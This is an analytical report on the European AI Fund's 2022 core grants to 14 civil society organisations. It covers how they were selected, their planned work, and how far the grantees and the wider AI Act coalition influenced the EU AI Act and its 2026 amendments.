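# The European AI and Society Fund's 2022 grants to civil society during the AI Act negotiations

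## The fund and the AI Act in 2022

In November 2022 the European AI Fund, a philanthropic fund in Brussels, awarded €1.9 million to 14 civil society organisations for policy and advocacy work on artificial intelligence (AI). Thirteen foundations funded the grants, which ran until November 2024. The recipients were non-profits with varied purposes. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute researches how to regulate data and AI, while the European Disability Forum represents people with disabilities.

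In 2022, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a regulation that sets rules for AI systems in every member state. The fund believed governments and the technology industry were shaping AI and its regulation without enough concern for the people AI affects. The grants were meant to give civil society groups the staff and knowledge to challenge them.

Most of the figures come from the fund itself, chiefly the European AI Fund's *Annual Report December 2021*, which covers the year up to December 2022. Few outside sources confirm them, and most of those are organisations with a stake in the fund. One grantee's notice, the European Disability Forum's *European AI Fund enables us to work in Disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same starting month.

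### The name of the grants

The fund made these awards through its Open Call 2022, its second open competition for proposals, and listed them as policy and advocacy grants. They are separate from the "Ecosystem Grants", a programme that began in 2023.

The confusion comes from the fund's frequent use of the word "ecosystem". It had talked of building one since its launch, and it took its framework from a 2020 report by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. That report listed ten things civil society must be able to do to influence AI policy, such as technical analysis, litigation and campaigning. The European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* (2021) explains that a counterweight to industry needs many kinds of organisation that build on one another's work. In 2022 the fund still used "ecosystem" only in this sense.

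The programme formally named Ecosystem Grants opened in June 2023, a few months after the fund had renamed itself the European AI & Society Fund. It offered up to €30,000 for a specific project, such as research or an event, from a total budget of €200,000. According to the fund's *Our Ecosystem Grants programme is now open!* (2023), organisations with money from either open call could not apply, so none of the 14 could have held both kinds of grant. The fund's *Announcing the new Ecosystem grantee partners* (2023) lists seven winners from 159 applicants. Their awards total €205,778.

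The European AI Fund's *Open Call 2022* (2022) offered core funding of €50,000 to €250,000. Core funding pays for an organisation's staff and general running costs, and the organisation can redirect it when the politics change. This makes it much more useful than a project grant of the same size for people following a law through several years of negotiation.

The smaller grants originated in the 2022 call. In *What we’ve learned from the 2022 Open Call*, Catherine Miller, the fund's director, regretted that only one applicant in ten had won a grant and planned to offer "more, smaller grants" the next year. The grants were smaller, but there were half as many of them. The fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* (2023) put the success rate at roughly one in twenty.

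### Thirteen foundations and one budget

The European AI Fund pools money from several foundations, which decide together who gets it. Seven foundations started it in September 2020: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. At its launch, the fund promised a first funding call worth €1 million (European AI Fund, 2020). Six more foundations had joined by the end of 2022, most recently Limelight Foundation from the Netherlands.

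The Network of European Foundations, an association through which foundations run joint programmes, hosts the fund. All 13 partner foundations have a seat on the fund's Steering Committee and elect its two co-chairs. The committee approved the 14 new grantees in October 2022. Miller and a programme manager, Alexandra Toth, ran the fund day to day. At least under the rules in the European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021), staff could approve up to €10,000 for an existing grantee but needed the co-chairs' consent for anything above that. Outside experts advised the partner foundations on grants, but the foundations had the final say.

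In 2022 the fund received €2,634,942. The Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, gave €594,884, about 23% of the total and more than twice what any other foundation gave. Limelight and Stiftung Mercator gave €250,000 each, Mozilla €233,262 and Luminate €227,211. Together, these five of the 13 foundations supplied nearly three fifths of the income. The Mott Foundation gave the least, €44,056.

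The European AI Fund paid out €2,105,871 in grants in 2022, out of total spending of €2,459,865. It had brought almost €2 million forward from 2021 and took about €2.17 million into 2023. Much of that balance was probably already committed. The awards to the 14 newcomers and the top-ups for earlier grantees came to about €2.46 million, more than the fund's entire grant payments for the year, so some of the money promised in 2022 was presumably paid later.

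Limelight, a foundation, gave money to a committee of 13 because it wanted to support people whom AI directly harms and did not have the capacity to do so alone. The European AI Fund had made a more general case for shared funds in its 2021 study, after interviews with civil society and other funders. Interviewees complained of duplicated work, and a shared fund can spot two organisations doing the same thing. It can also take a chance on an unproven applicant more easily than a single donor can. The fund was arguing for its own existence, but the argument is reasonable.

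The sums were still modest. The €1.9 million averaged about €68,000 a year for each of the 14 organisations over two years, which might pay for one experienced member of staff. The European Commission was then planning to invest €1 billion a year in AI.

### The 2021 cohort

The fund already had 16 policy grantees when the 14 arrived. The 16 had won the first open call and received support since April 2021. The distinction between the two groups matters because most of what the fund has published about its influence on the AI Act concerns the earlier group.

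The fund raised the first call's budget from €1 million to €1.55 million, citing the urgency of the work. According to the European AI Fund's *Announcing our open call grantees*, the awards ranged from €50,000 to €130,000. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, received the largest. One of the smallest went to ANEC, which represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards.

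In both open calls, the fund sought two kinds of applicant. Some already worked on AI and needed more capacity for lobbying, such as AlgorithmWatch or European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. Others knew a particular community well but had done little or no work on AI. The first cohort included networks working for undocumented migrants, sex workers and people with chronic diseases, as well as the European Network Against Racism (ENAR).

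The fund wanted both because the existing debate was too narrow. Digital rights groups had led it and had naturally concentrated on their own subjects, above all privacy and surveillance. They can find the loophole in a draft article, but they are less likely to know how an automated system affects an undocumented worker or a chronically ill patient, and a law that they alone had scrutinised would probably have gaps there. The European AI Fund's *Announcing our funding strategy for 2022* adds a political worry, that the more basic objections of social and racial justice groups would fade as the negotiations went on unless somebody was there to keep making them.

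The European AI Fund reported that grantees new to AI were slow to start and that people with the right combination of skills were hard to recruit. ENAR's project did not start until September 2022, 17 months after its grant began, because of hiring delays. Some grantees also found the Act itself hard to work on, since the Commission had framed it around consumer protection and technical standards, in language very different from that of anti-discrimination campaigns.

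The original grants lasted 12 to 18 months, and the European AI Fund saw within a few months that this was too short. Grantees were using the money to create new posts, and good policy officers are hard to attract or keep on contracts that are about to run out. The AI Act was also going to take longer than 18 months. So in 2022 the fund added about €560,000 and extended its support to April 2023.

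For most of the 16, this continued the grant at its old monthly rate. EDRi's €120,000 for 18 months became €160,000 for 24, and the grant to Access Now, another digital rights organisation, rose from €100,000 to €133,333. But the grant to Glitch, a British charity that campaigns against online abuse, almost doubled to €208,576, while ENAR's, which had started late, stayed at €120,000. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to about €2.11 million for the cohort, while the total given in the fund's text for the second call is €2.15 million.

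### The AI Act's timetable

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts the proposal for an EU regulation. The European Parliament and the Council can then change it. In Parliament, a lead member called the rapporteur steers the text through committee, other members propose amendments, and the full Parliament votes on a position. In the Council, the member states' governments negotiate a common position, known as a general approach. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet in private with the Commission, in what is called a trilogue, to agree on a single text. Both institutions must formally adopt that text before it becomes law.

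The people worth lobbying change as a proposed EU law moves through negotiations. During Parliament's committee stage, an organisation can send a proposed amendment to any member willing to table it. Organisations influence the Council mostly through national ministries. By the trilogue, a few negotiators control the text, and they mostly choose between wordings that Parliament and the Council have already proposed.

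The AI Act and the fund's grants overlapped as follows.

| Date | AI Act | The fund's grants |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | Support for the 2021 cohort begins |
| 2022 | Parliament's committees work on amendments | The fund extends the 2021 cohort's grants |
| November 2022 | Governments are close to a deal in the Council | The 14 new grants begin |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach | |
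| April 2023 | | The 2021 cohort's extension ends |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Ecosystem Grants open |
| December 2023 | The trilogue ends in a political agreement | |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
| November 2024 | | The 14 grants end |

The 2021 cohort received its money in the same month as the proposal and could work on the law almost from the start. The 14 newcomers started about a month before the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, too late to influence it much. *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a briefing from the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes this position, known as the general approach, as the end of months of talks among governments and as broadly friendlier to business than the Commission's draft. The Council's text added a further test for classifying systems as "high-risk", the category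 with the heaviest obligations. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) explains that governments had also narrowed the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods.

Parliament was a better prospect. Civil society groups had expected since 2021 that it might press for wider prohibitions while the Council tried to exempt law enforcement, and at the end of 2022 Parliament's vote was still about six months away. But the 14 were joining late even there. Members had been tabling amendments during 2022, and according to the fund, several earlier grantees had already given them proposals.

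The fund was almost certainly aware of this, because its call for proposals in the summer of 2022 focused on enforcement and the technical standards that would follow the legislation and turn general legal duties into instructions for engineers. In its 2022 strategy, the fund had also asked for organisations that could act as watchdogs once the Act was in place. Miller found the same shift among the applicants, many of whom wanted to see new rules enforced in their own countries or to challenge the use of AI in welfare systems there.

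## How the 14 organisations were chosen and what each received

### The terms of the call

The European AI Fund (2022) offered up to €1.8 million through the Open Call 2022 and aimed for grants of €50,000 to €250,000 over two years. Applications closed on 25 July 2022. All of it was core funding, so organisations could not apply with one-off projects. As in the first call, the fund wanted both AI specialists and organisations from other fields, and hoped the specialists would share their knowledge with the others.

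Applicants had to be non-profits registered in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the UK or one of six Western Balkan countries. Universities qualified, as did social enterprises that distribute no profits. The 16 winners of the first call could not apply, because the fund was discussing renewals with them separately.

Under the call, the fund would not pay for pure communications or marketing, or for research unless the applicant had a clear plan for using it to influence AI policy or support other civil society groups. It would consider new technology only if building it helped an organisation's advocacy.

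The assessors had five criteria: how urgent the issue was, whether the grant would build capacity for advocacy, the applicant's record and potential for impact, what it would add to civil society's work on AI, and whether it could keep going over the long term. They also compared applications, because the fund wanted a mixture of countries, subjects and methods. The fund could therefore reject a strong applicant because another proposed something similar. Applicants also had to describe their approach to diversity and inclusion, but the fund promised that the answers would not affect its decisions.

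### From 143 applications to 14 grants

First-stage applications were only a page or two long and needed no detailed budget, because Miller wanted civil society groups to spend their time on their causes rather than on applications. In the first call, 93% of applicants had received no grant. While the call was open, the fund held seven online sessions where organisations could find out whether the grants suited them. Very few of the applications were completely unsuitable.

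The European AI Fund received 143 applications from 33 countries and invited 32 organisations to write a full proposal. Each of the 32 received a summary of its first application's strengths and weaknesses. The fund also paid a consultant to help nine of the smaller organisations, since established ones employ fundraisers while smaller ones rely on volunteers who write applications after work.

Three of those nine won grants, compared with 11 of the 23 that had no mentor. This is very weak evidence about whether the mentoring worked. The numbers are tiny, and the fund had picked the nine because they were small organisations, so they may well have done worse without help.

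Representatives of the partner foundations assessed the applications with advice from five outside experts. In the first round, the experts had seen only the full proposals and had not attended the selection meeting, so the European AI Fund concluded that it should involve them much earlier. In the 2022 call, it therefore promised a selection committee of staff, foundations and outside experts, but the annual report describes a committee of foundation representatives with "input" from the experts.

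The assessment took just over two months, and the successful applicants had contracts about three months after the July deadline. The first call had taken five months from its deadline in November 2020 to the announcement in April 2021. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that won a grant, said the two stages took more than four months, presumably because it counted the time before the deadline.

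The fund awarded grants to 9.8% of applicants, compared with 7.3% in the first call (16 of 220) and 4.4% for the Ecosystem Grants in 2023 (7 of 159). It made two fewer grants than in the first call, so the rate rose only because there were fewer applicants.

Most rejections came at the first stage, which about 22% of applicants passed. Of those who then wrote a full proposal, 44% succeeded and the other 18 were rejected. The short first stage spared the 111 organisations rejected earlier from writing a long proposal.

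### The 14 grants

The descriptions below condense the plans in the European AI Fund's annual report, which date from the start of the grants.

| Organisation | Country | Amount | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Justice | Netherlands | €250,000 | Lawsuits led by communities that technology harms |
| Eticas Foundation | Spain | €247,196 | Promoting audits, public registers and certification of algorithms |
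| SHARE Foundation and Politiscope | Serbia | €194,000 | Monitoring AI surveillance and AI legislation in Serbia and Croatia |
| European Disability Forum | Belgium | €185,600 | Accessibility and protection from discrimination in AI law |
| Global Health Advocates | France | €145,706 | Scrutinising AI policy and spending in French healthcare |
| Fair Trials Europe | Belgium | €144,933 | Safeguards and bans for AI in policing and criminal justice |
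| Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | Germany | €132,000 | Advocacy and legal groundwork on automated content moderation |
| EuroMed Rights | Denmark | €120,000 | Investigating AI in asylum procedures and migration monitoring |
| Homo Digitalis | Greece | €108,000 | Hiring staff to watch AI in policing and border control |
| Danes je nov dan | Slovenia | €107,200 | Building a coalition to scrutinise public-sector AI |
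| Ada Lovelace Institute | UK | €88,000 | Research and advocacy on the AI Act, liability rules and standards |
| Algorithm Audit | Netherlands | €79,700 | Independent commissions on ethical problems in specific algorithms |
| Fundación Ciudadana Civio | Spain | €60,000 | Investigating algorithms in Spanish public services |
| European Council of Autistic People (EUCAP) | Czech Republic | €42,600 | Surveying autistic people about AI and training advocates |

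The grants total €1,904,935, about €105,000 more than the call's ceiling. The mean grant was about €136,000 and the median €126,000. Systemic Justice and Eticas together received 26% of the money, and the four smallest grants combined were only slightly larger than Systemic Justice's.

EUCAP's grant was below the call's stated minimum of €50,000. The call presented this funding range as an aim and allowed for differences in what organisations needed, so EUCAP may have asked for less.

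The median grant was €63,000 a year, enough for roughly one post in Brussels or Berlin, though it would probably cover more in Athens. Homo Digitalis, which received €54,000 a year, planned to employ a full-time director for its AI work and also advertised for a fundraising manager as part of the grant. Systemic Justice's €125,000 a year might have paid for two posts, and EUCAP's €21,300 for part of one.

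The second call spread the money much more widely across Europe. In the first, 100 of the 220 applications came from the UK, Belgium and Germany, and 13 of the 16 winners were based there, nine of them in Belgium. Only four of the 14 new grantees were based in those three countries, and the 14 came from 11 countries in total. This suited a call concerned with future enforcement, because national authorities would do much of the enforcing and an organisation in Brussels is unlikely to notice what software a ministry in Slovenia, for example, is buying.

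Some of the winners already had connections with the fund. The Ada Lovelace Institute had received €45,000 from the fund's earlier programme on technology in the pandemic. In 2022 the fund hired Eticas to research EU investment in AI. Nani Jansen Reventlow, the founder of Systemic Justice, had been one of the outside experts in the first round, when she directed the Digital Freedom Fund.

None of this broke the rules, which excluded only the winners of the first open call, and it isn't evidence of favouritism. Few people in Europe worked on these questions, so the fund was bound to deal with some of them more than once. The fund named all five of its experts after the first round but gave only their number in its report on 2022, which makes the selection harder to judge.

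### What the grantees planned to do

The largest group was the national watchdogs, four grantees that received about €555,000 in total. Danes je nov dan thought that researchers, engineers and politicians were dominating Slovenia's discussion of AI, and it wanted a coalition of non-profits in place before the government introduced its first important AI systems. SHARE Foundation and Politiscope planned to track AI projects in Serbia and Croatia and hoped that others could copy their method. Global Health Advocates wanted to document how AI affects access to healthcare in France. Homo Digitalis described itself as the only digital rights organisation in Greece, and until then volunteers had done all of its work.

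Two grantees, which received €382,000, worked mainly through the courts. Systemic Justice wanted communities harmed by technology to direct the lawsuits themselves. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German organisation that brings test cases on civil rights, already litigated over automated decisions and wanted to add advocacy. Its plan concentrated on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and on a proposal that could have required messaging services to scan users' communications with AI filters. The plan hardly dealt with the AI Act.

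Civio received €60,000 and was the only grantee whose main method was investigative journalism, although it also went to court. It had spent three years examining automated systems in the Spanish public sector, especially BOSCO, a program that checks applications for help with electricity bills. The government had cited national security and copyright to resist calls for transparency, and Civio wanted to expose these arguments.

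Algorithm Audit and Eticas received about €327,000. Both specialised in auditing, which means examining how an automated system works and whether it treats people fairly. Algorithm Audit convened independent commissions to advise on ethical problems in particular cases and tested tools for detecting bias. Eticas wanted to turn its auditing experience into policy through certification and public registers of algorithms.

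Three grantees, which together received about €353,000, concentrated on European policy. Fair Trials Europe wanted a ban on the most harmful uses of AI in policing and criminal justice and planned to develop its proposals with people affected by such systems. EuroMed Rights, a network of 70 organisations in 30 countries, wanted to find out who builds the systems that process asylum claims or predict migration, and what data goes into them. The Ada Lovelace Institute planned research on the AI Act and on a proposed directive about liability for harm from AI.

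The remaining two, which received about €228,000, represented people whom AI affects. The European Disability Forum had an ambitious programme covering the EU institutions, national ministries and standards bodies, as well as training for its own members. EUCAP, which was at an earlier stage, first wanted to find out which uses of AI autistic people considered helpful or acceptable, so that it could train volunteers to present those views to legislators and companies.

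These groups overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Disability Forum and Fair Trials Europe were the only three of the 14 that definitely intended to work on the content of European AI legislation. They received 22% of the money. SHARE and Politiscope might count as a fourth, since their plan covered both the development and the implementation of AI legislation.

By contrast, every grantee except EUCAP planned some work on enforcement or on how authorities and companies were already using AI. That includes the three that wanted to change the legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for instance, also intended to help write technical standards, and Fair Trials Europe wanted safeguards enforced in individual countries.

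The final text of the AI Act is therefore a poor measure of what most of these grants achieved. Civio, for example, could have done everything it promised without changing the Act's text.

### Problems with the round

Miller published an account of the round soon after announcing the winners. She was most struck by how few applications dealt with racial discrimination or climate, two areas where she thought AI could do the most harm.

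After the first call, the European AI Fund concluded that an open competition would not attract a diverse set of applicants by itself, and that it should look for neglected subjects and countries and approach organisations directly. Its strategy for 2022 made filling gaps in the first cohort a priority. The second call did this much better for countries than for subjects. Systemic Justice and Fair Trials Europe both dealt with policing, where racial discrimination is a central issue, but none of the 14 was a climate organisation.

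Miller promised to investigate the gaps with the fund's partners. In 2023, the European AI & Society Fund gave two of its small grants to Equinox, which works for racial justice, and to a federation of Muslim youth and student organisations. But it again received only a few applications on climate and still called the subject a substantial gap.

The assessors also struggled to compare the applicants, a task Miller likened to "comparing apples and oranges". They had to choose between large organisations with a record of changing policy, newcomers to AI and exhausted volunteers who wanted to turn professional. A single ranking can't do this well, because large organisations will usually look safer and the volunteers will usually need the money more. Miller proposed sorting future applications into groups and comparing them within each group. That would make the comparisons easier, but the fund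 would still have to decide how much money each group should get.

The fund was offering core funding, but at the second stage it asked organisations to break their request down by type of cost so it could see how they had arrived at the amount. This also confused applicants, who reasonably wondered whether it was core funding at all. Miller had no solution yet.

Some of the winners' plans look much like projects. The European Disability Forum spoke of "a project around Disability-Inclusive AI", and SHARE and Politiscope's plan had a project name, Monitoring AI-backed Surveillance Architectures. This may not have mattered much if the fund let them change course later. The European AI & Society Fund's *How we approach diversity, equity and inclusion* describes a general move from core grants tied to advocacy towards core grants with more freedom.

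The fast timetable spared applicants a long wait but put heavy pressure on the staff, the foundations and the outside experts. Miller wanted more time next time and more thought about where outside advice was most useful. But the fund then promised a decision within a month on its Ecosystem Grants. It found that it could not read 159 applications that quickly and also give unsuccessful applicants detailed individual feedback.

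That programme also showed the limits of smaller grants, Miller's answer to the low success rate. Applicants asked for €4.5 million, more than 20 times the budget. The staff found that distributing €200,000 took about as much work as distributing €2 million when the number of applications was similar. Small grants help organisations that need only a little money, but they create a lot of work for a small team relative to the amount distributed. Demand has kept growing since, and the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports a record 325 proposals in 2025.

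Miller also complained that many applicants never explained what problem they would solve. They assumed that AI was generally bad and that everyone agreed, when the fund wanted to know where it was doing harm and why that mattered. Others listed activities without saying what these would change or which decision-makers they needed to persuade.

The fund may be partly to blame. In its published criteria, it asked why the work was urgent and how the applicant made change happen, but it did not explicitly ask applicants to describe the problem. Adding that question to the form might have helped more than advice given afterwards.

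Miller's last complaint was that many applicants did not say why they needed the money. They described their successes so well that they seemed to be managing without it, and she saw little point in paying for work that would happen anyway. Homo Digitalis could easily explain its need because it had no paid staff. Civio had been monitoring algorithms when it had time and wanted to do so consistently. It is less clear what the Ada Lovelace Institute would not have done without its €88,000, because it already had a strategy for its work on data and AI running to 2024.

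## What the grants contributed to the AI Act

### From salaries to amendments

Grantees spent most of the fund's money on staff. A grantee hired a policy officer or a technical specialist, who read the draft Act and worked out how it would affect the people the organisation represented. That person wrote alternative wording, agreed a position with allied organisations and offered the wording to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to table as an amendment. If enough MEPs supported the amendment, it became part of Parliament's position for the trilogue.

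Health Action International, which works on access to medicines and was part of the 2021 cohort, met several MEPs who admitted that they knew little about AI in healthcare. They were inclined to follow the pharmaceutical and medical technology lobby, which wanted the Act to exclude medical devices. The organisation suggested stricter wording, and left-wing, Green and conservative MEPs tabled several amendments, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report* for 2022.

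The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a 2021 grantee, hired a technology fellow. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023), this gave legislators expertise they could otherwise get only from industry. ICCL found errors in the draft Act, proposed corrections and briefed all the major political groups in Parliament. By ICCL's own account, its recommendations appeared in more than 100 amendments.

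That number dates from the end of 2022, before Parliament had voted, so it must count amendments that MEPs had tabled, not ones that Parliament had adopted. This makes it less impressive, especially since MEPs tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the Act in committee.

A less prominent document, the Commission's request for technical standards under the Act, provides better evidence. ICCL pointed out mistakes in the draft that could have let developers measure a system's performance in the wrong way, and the Commission corrected them. The European AI & Society Fund reports that no other organisation had noticed these mistakes. If so, ICCL probably prompted the correction.

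The fund also credits ICCL with arguing for rules on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, but there are other obvious explanations for those rules. The Council had already included general-purpose AI in its general approach of December 2022, and ChatGPT, released a week earlier, soon made the subject very hard for Parliament to ignore.

### The AI Act coalition

EDRi and Access Now coordinated the AI Act coalition, which included several other organisations from the 2021 cohort. In November 2021, 123 organisations signed the coalition's joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. It called for bans on the most harmful uses of AI, duties for the organisations that use risky systems, and rights for the people affected. AlgorithmWatch helped produce the statement and based its later advocacy on it.

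The coalition then worked through the draft issue by issue. Access Now reported that MEPs had tabled every one of its amendments, many of them through one or both of Parliament's rapporteurs, and EDRi said that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". EDRi used part of its extended grant to pay other organisations in the coalition, and the fund gave small additional grants for coordination meetings. This was probably money well spent, because groups that lobby separately can easily undermine one another by offering MEPs competing versions of the same clause.

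As part of this wider effort, EDRi, Access Now, the Refugee Law Lab and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, coordinated the ProtectNotSurveil campaign. Its call for the Act to protect people on the move had the support of 200 organisations and academics. Parliament agreed to put border surveillance and tools for forecasting migration under the stricter rules for high-risk systems, but not to the outright ban the campaigners wanted. The European AI & Society Fund acknowledges this failure and attributes the difficulty partly to lobbying by police and security bodies.

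In November 2022, the fund and Civitates, another pooled fund, held a two-day meeting for 40 people from their grantees, many of whom had never met in person. The most concrete result was a working group on health, which focused mostly on the proposed European Health Data Space rather than the AI Act. The meeting came too late to shape the coalition's main demands, which were already a year old.

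### What the 2022 cohort did

The fund's October 2023 impact report is its fullest account of its grantees' influence on the Act, but it covers only the 2021 cohort, 16 organisations that had reported to the fund in April 2023. The 14 newer grantees had not yet submitted written reports, so the fund left them out, saying only that many were active in joint coalitions. The report's long list of demands that Parliament adopted is therefore not evidence of what the Open Call 2022 grants achieved.

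Two of the 14 do appear in the impact report, as partners of Access Now. Technology companies had argued that emotion recognition, software meant to detect feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals, should not be restricted because it could help autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked EUCAP and the European Disability Forum for their views. Both doubted that autistic people needed the technology or that it could work, and the coalition used EUCAP's comments in its position on the Act.

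This is a good example of what the fund hoped for when it gave grants to groups outside the digital rights field. A privacy organisation could not have answered the companies' argument with the same authority. But the fund does not say when the first contact took place, which may have been before the grants, and Access Now had taken the initiative.

Among individual grantees, the European Disability Forum has the strongest claim to have influenced the Act. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* states that the forum's advocacy led Parliament to include accessibility requirements in its position. The final Act also obliges providers of high-risk systems to meet the EU's accessibility rules. The forum lobbied for this, so some influence is very plausible. But the coalition had asked for accessibility since 2021, and the forum was campaigning on the Act before it received its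 grant.

For the other three grantees closest to the legislation, the fund describes activity more than results:

- Fair Trials had been calling since 2021 for a ban on predictive policing, meaning software that forecasts who will commit crimes or where. The fund's entry for 2023 repeats the aims of its grant and names no change to the Act.
- EuroMed Rights produced two reports on AI and other technology in EU migration policy and at the Mediterranean border. They could have supported ProtectNotSurveil's arguments, but the fund does not connect them to any amendment.
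- The Ada Lovelace Institute supplied research and briefings on the Act, on liability and on standards. The fund calls it a "go-to resource" for several policymakers without naming them or their decisions.

Separately from the 14 awards, the fund gave €40,000 to the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation in Brussels, for a grant running from November 2022 to October 2023. The fund wanted to give civil society better access to the Council, which grantees found opaque and largely closed to them. Panoptykon, a Polish watchdog in the 2021 cohort, believed it had influenced its government's position, but few organisations could lobby each of the 27 governments.

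CDT Europe organised discussions between civil society and officials from the EU institutions and member states. One was a roundtable hosted by Spain, which chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated for the governments in the trilogue. There, groups could put their case directly to member states at the most important stage of the negotiations. The European AI & Society Fund says the event was well received but does not identify any government that changed its mind. Access at that stage was still a sensible use of €40,000.

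### What the coalition asked for and what it got

The table compares the coalition's main demands with Parliament's June 2023 position and the Act as adopted in 2024. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Subject | Coalition's demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Full ban in public spaces, both live and on recordings | Ban on live use; recordings only for serious crime and with a court's approval | Article 5 bans live police use but allows exceptions, such as searches for missing people and terrorist threats; police may search recordings with authorisation |
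| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Article 5 bans it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Ban on predictions about people and places | Broad ban covering profiling, location and past offences | Article 5 bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |
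| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Required of all deployers of high-risk systems | Required of nearly all of them | Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses in credit and insurance |
| Migration | Ban on profiling migrants and on forecasts used to stop them | No general ban; border surveillance and forecasting become high-risk | Under Article 6 and its annex, several border and asylum systems are high-risk, but forecasting is not |
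| Complaints | Rights to complain and to receive an explanation | Both rights, plus a right to challenge the authority in court | Article 85 lets people and organisations complain; Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
| Who decides that a system is high-risk | The law's list decides, with no opt-out | Providers can claim an exemption but must notify an authority, which can object | Article 6 lets providers exempt themselves if they meet set conditions, document their reasons and register the system; systems that profile people cannot be exempt |

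Parliament adopted much of what the coalition wanted, but negotiators removed a good deal of it in the trilogue. The coalition's demands on complaints came closest to surviving intact. Its largest defeat was over who decides whether a system is high-risk. The fund's impact report had warned that industry wanted companies to decide this for their own systems, and the final Article 6 largely allows them to.

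The exception for medical uses of emotion recognition could matter to EUCAP in particular, because a company might present a product for autistic pupils as medical.

The Commission's 2021 draft is a fairer baseline for judging the campaigners' results than Parliament's position alone, because Parliament always expects to give something up. The draft contained no ban on emotion recognition or predictive policing, no fundamental rights impact assessment and no right for individuals to complain or demand an explanation. The final Act is clearly closer to the coalition's demands on those four subjects. The changes on live biometric identification and migration are modest, and the final text is worse for the coalition on classification because it includes an exemption that the draft did not have.

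The fund has sometimes overstated these results. In its annual report for 2023, it wrote that developers and deployers will need to assess how AI affects fundamental rights. Developers of high-risk systems must consider such risks, but the assessment requirement in Article 27 does not cover most private companies that only use those systems. The fund was more careful about the bans, which it called partial in the same report.

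### How much of this was the fund's doing?

Nearly all the evidence of influence comes from the grantees, who were reporting to a funder that would decide whether to renew their grants. The fund then summarised their reports for the foundations that pay for it. This reporting could overstate the grantees' influence even if everyone was honest, because an organisation that has lobbied for a clause for two years will notice its own part in the result more than anyone else's.

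Two pieces of evidence that the coalition mattered come from outside the fund's circle. The fund reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, publicly acknowledged the role of Access Now's and EDRi's campaigns in the debate on facial recognition. In September 2023, *Time* magazine named EDRi's Sarah Chander among the 100 most influential people in AI. Both concern the 2021 cohort, and neither links a grant to a clause in the Act.

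Many others wanted the same things. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces and on most emotion recognition. That October, several weeks before the coalition published its joint statement, Parliament passed a resolution against predictive policing and facial recognition in public spaces. Campaigners had lobbied for that resolution, so it doesn't show that they had no influence. But Parliament clearly had a sympathetic majority early on, and EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign against biometric surveillance had begun in 2020, before the fund made its first policy grants.

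The fund's reports do not compare its grantees with similar organisations that worked without its money. The fund could have compared them with the applicants it rejected. The grants would look less decisive if several of those applicants had gone on to lobby for the same amendments with other funding, and more decisive if most had dropped the subject. Even this comparison would have somewhat overstated the grants' effect, because the fund chose its grantees partly for their potential.

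The European AI & Society Fund estimates that the technology industry spends €113 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 60 times what the fund paid out in grants in 2023. That figure covers every subject the industry lobbies on, but the industry still had far more money. Governments also fought for exceptions for their police and border agencies. Given this opposition, a clause that survived in weakened form may be a considerable success, and some of the coalition's work may have prevented worse texts that will never become public.

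The fund's strongest claim is that its grants increased civil society's capacity. They paid for staff posts, and some organisations, such as the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, had done no comparable work before. It is reasonable to believe that without this money the coalition would have been smaller, less well coordinated and less informed about migration or disability. It is much harder to believe that any particular ban depended on the grants. The case for the 2022 cohort is more limited still. Its members plausibly contributed on accessibility, provided useful evidence on emotion recognition, and supported a campaign whose main demands others had already written.

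### The Digital Omnibus

Some of these provisions have since changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and remains the law as of December 2026.

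The bans that the coalition helped to obtain remain in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including the original eight, which have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Impact assessments are also still required, in a lighter form. Deployers can now reuse relevant parts of the assessments they already make under data protection law, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire to simplify the work. This could reduce duplication, but it could also encourage organisations to treat questions about discrimination or access to services as privacy paperwork, which is roughly what the coalition wanted to avoid.

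Providers can still exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register such systems in the EU's database, which would have made the exemptions almost invisible to outsiders. Under the final law, providers must still register these systems but can submit less information. For watchdogs, the registration requirement is probably the most important provision that survived, because they need to know about an exemption to challenge it.

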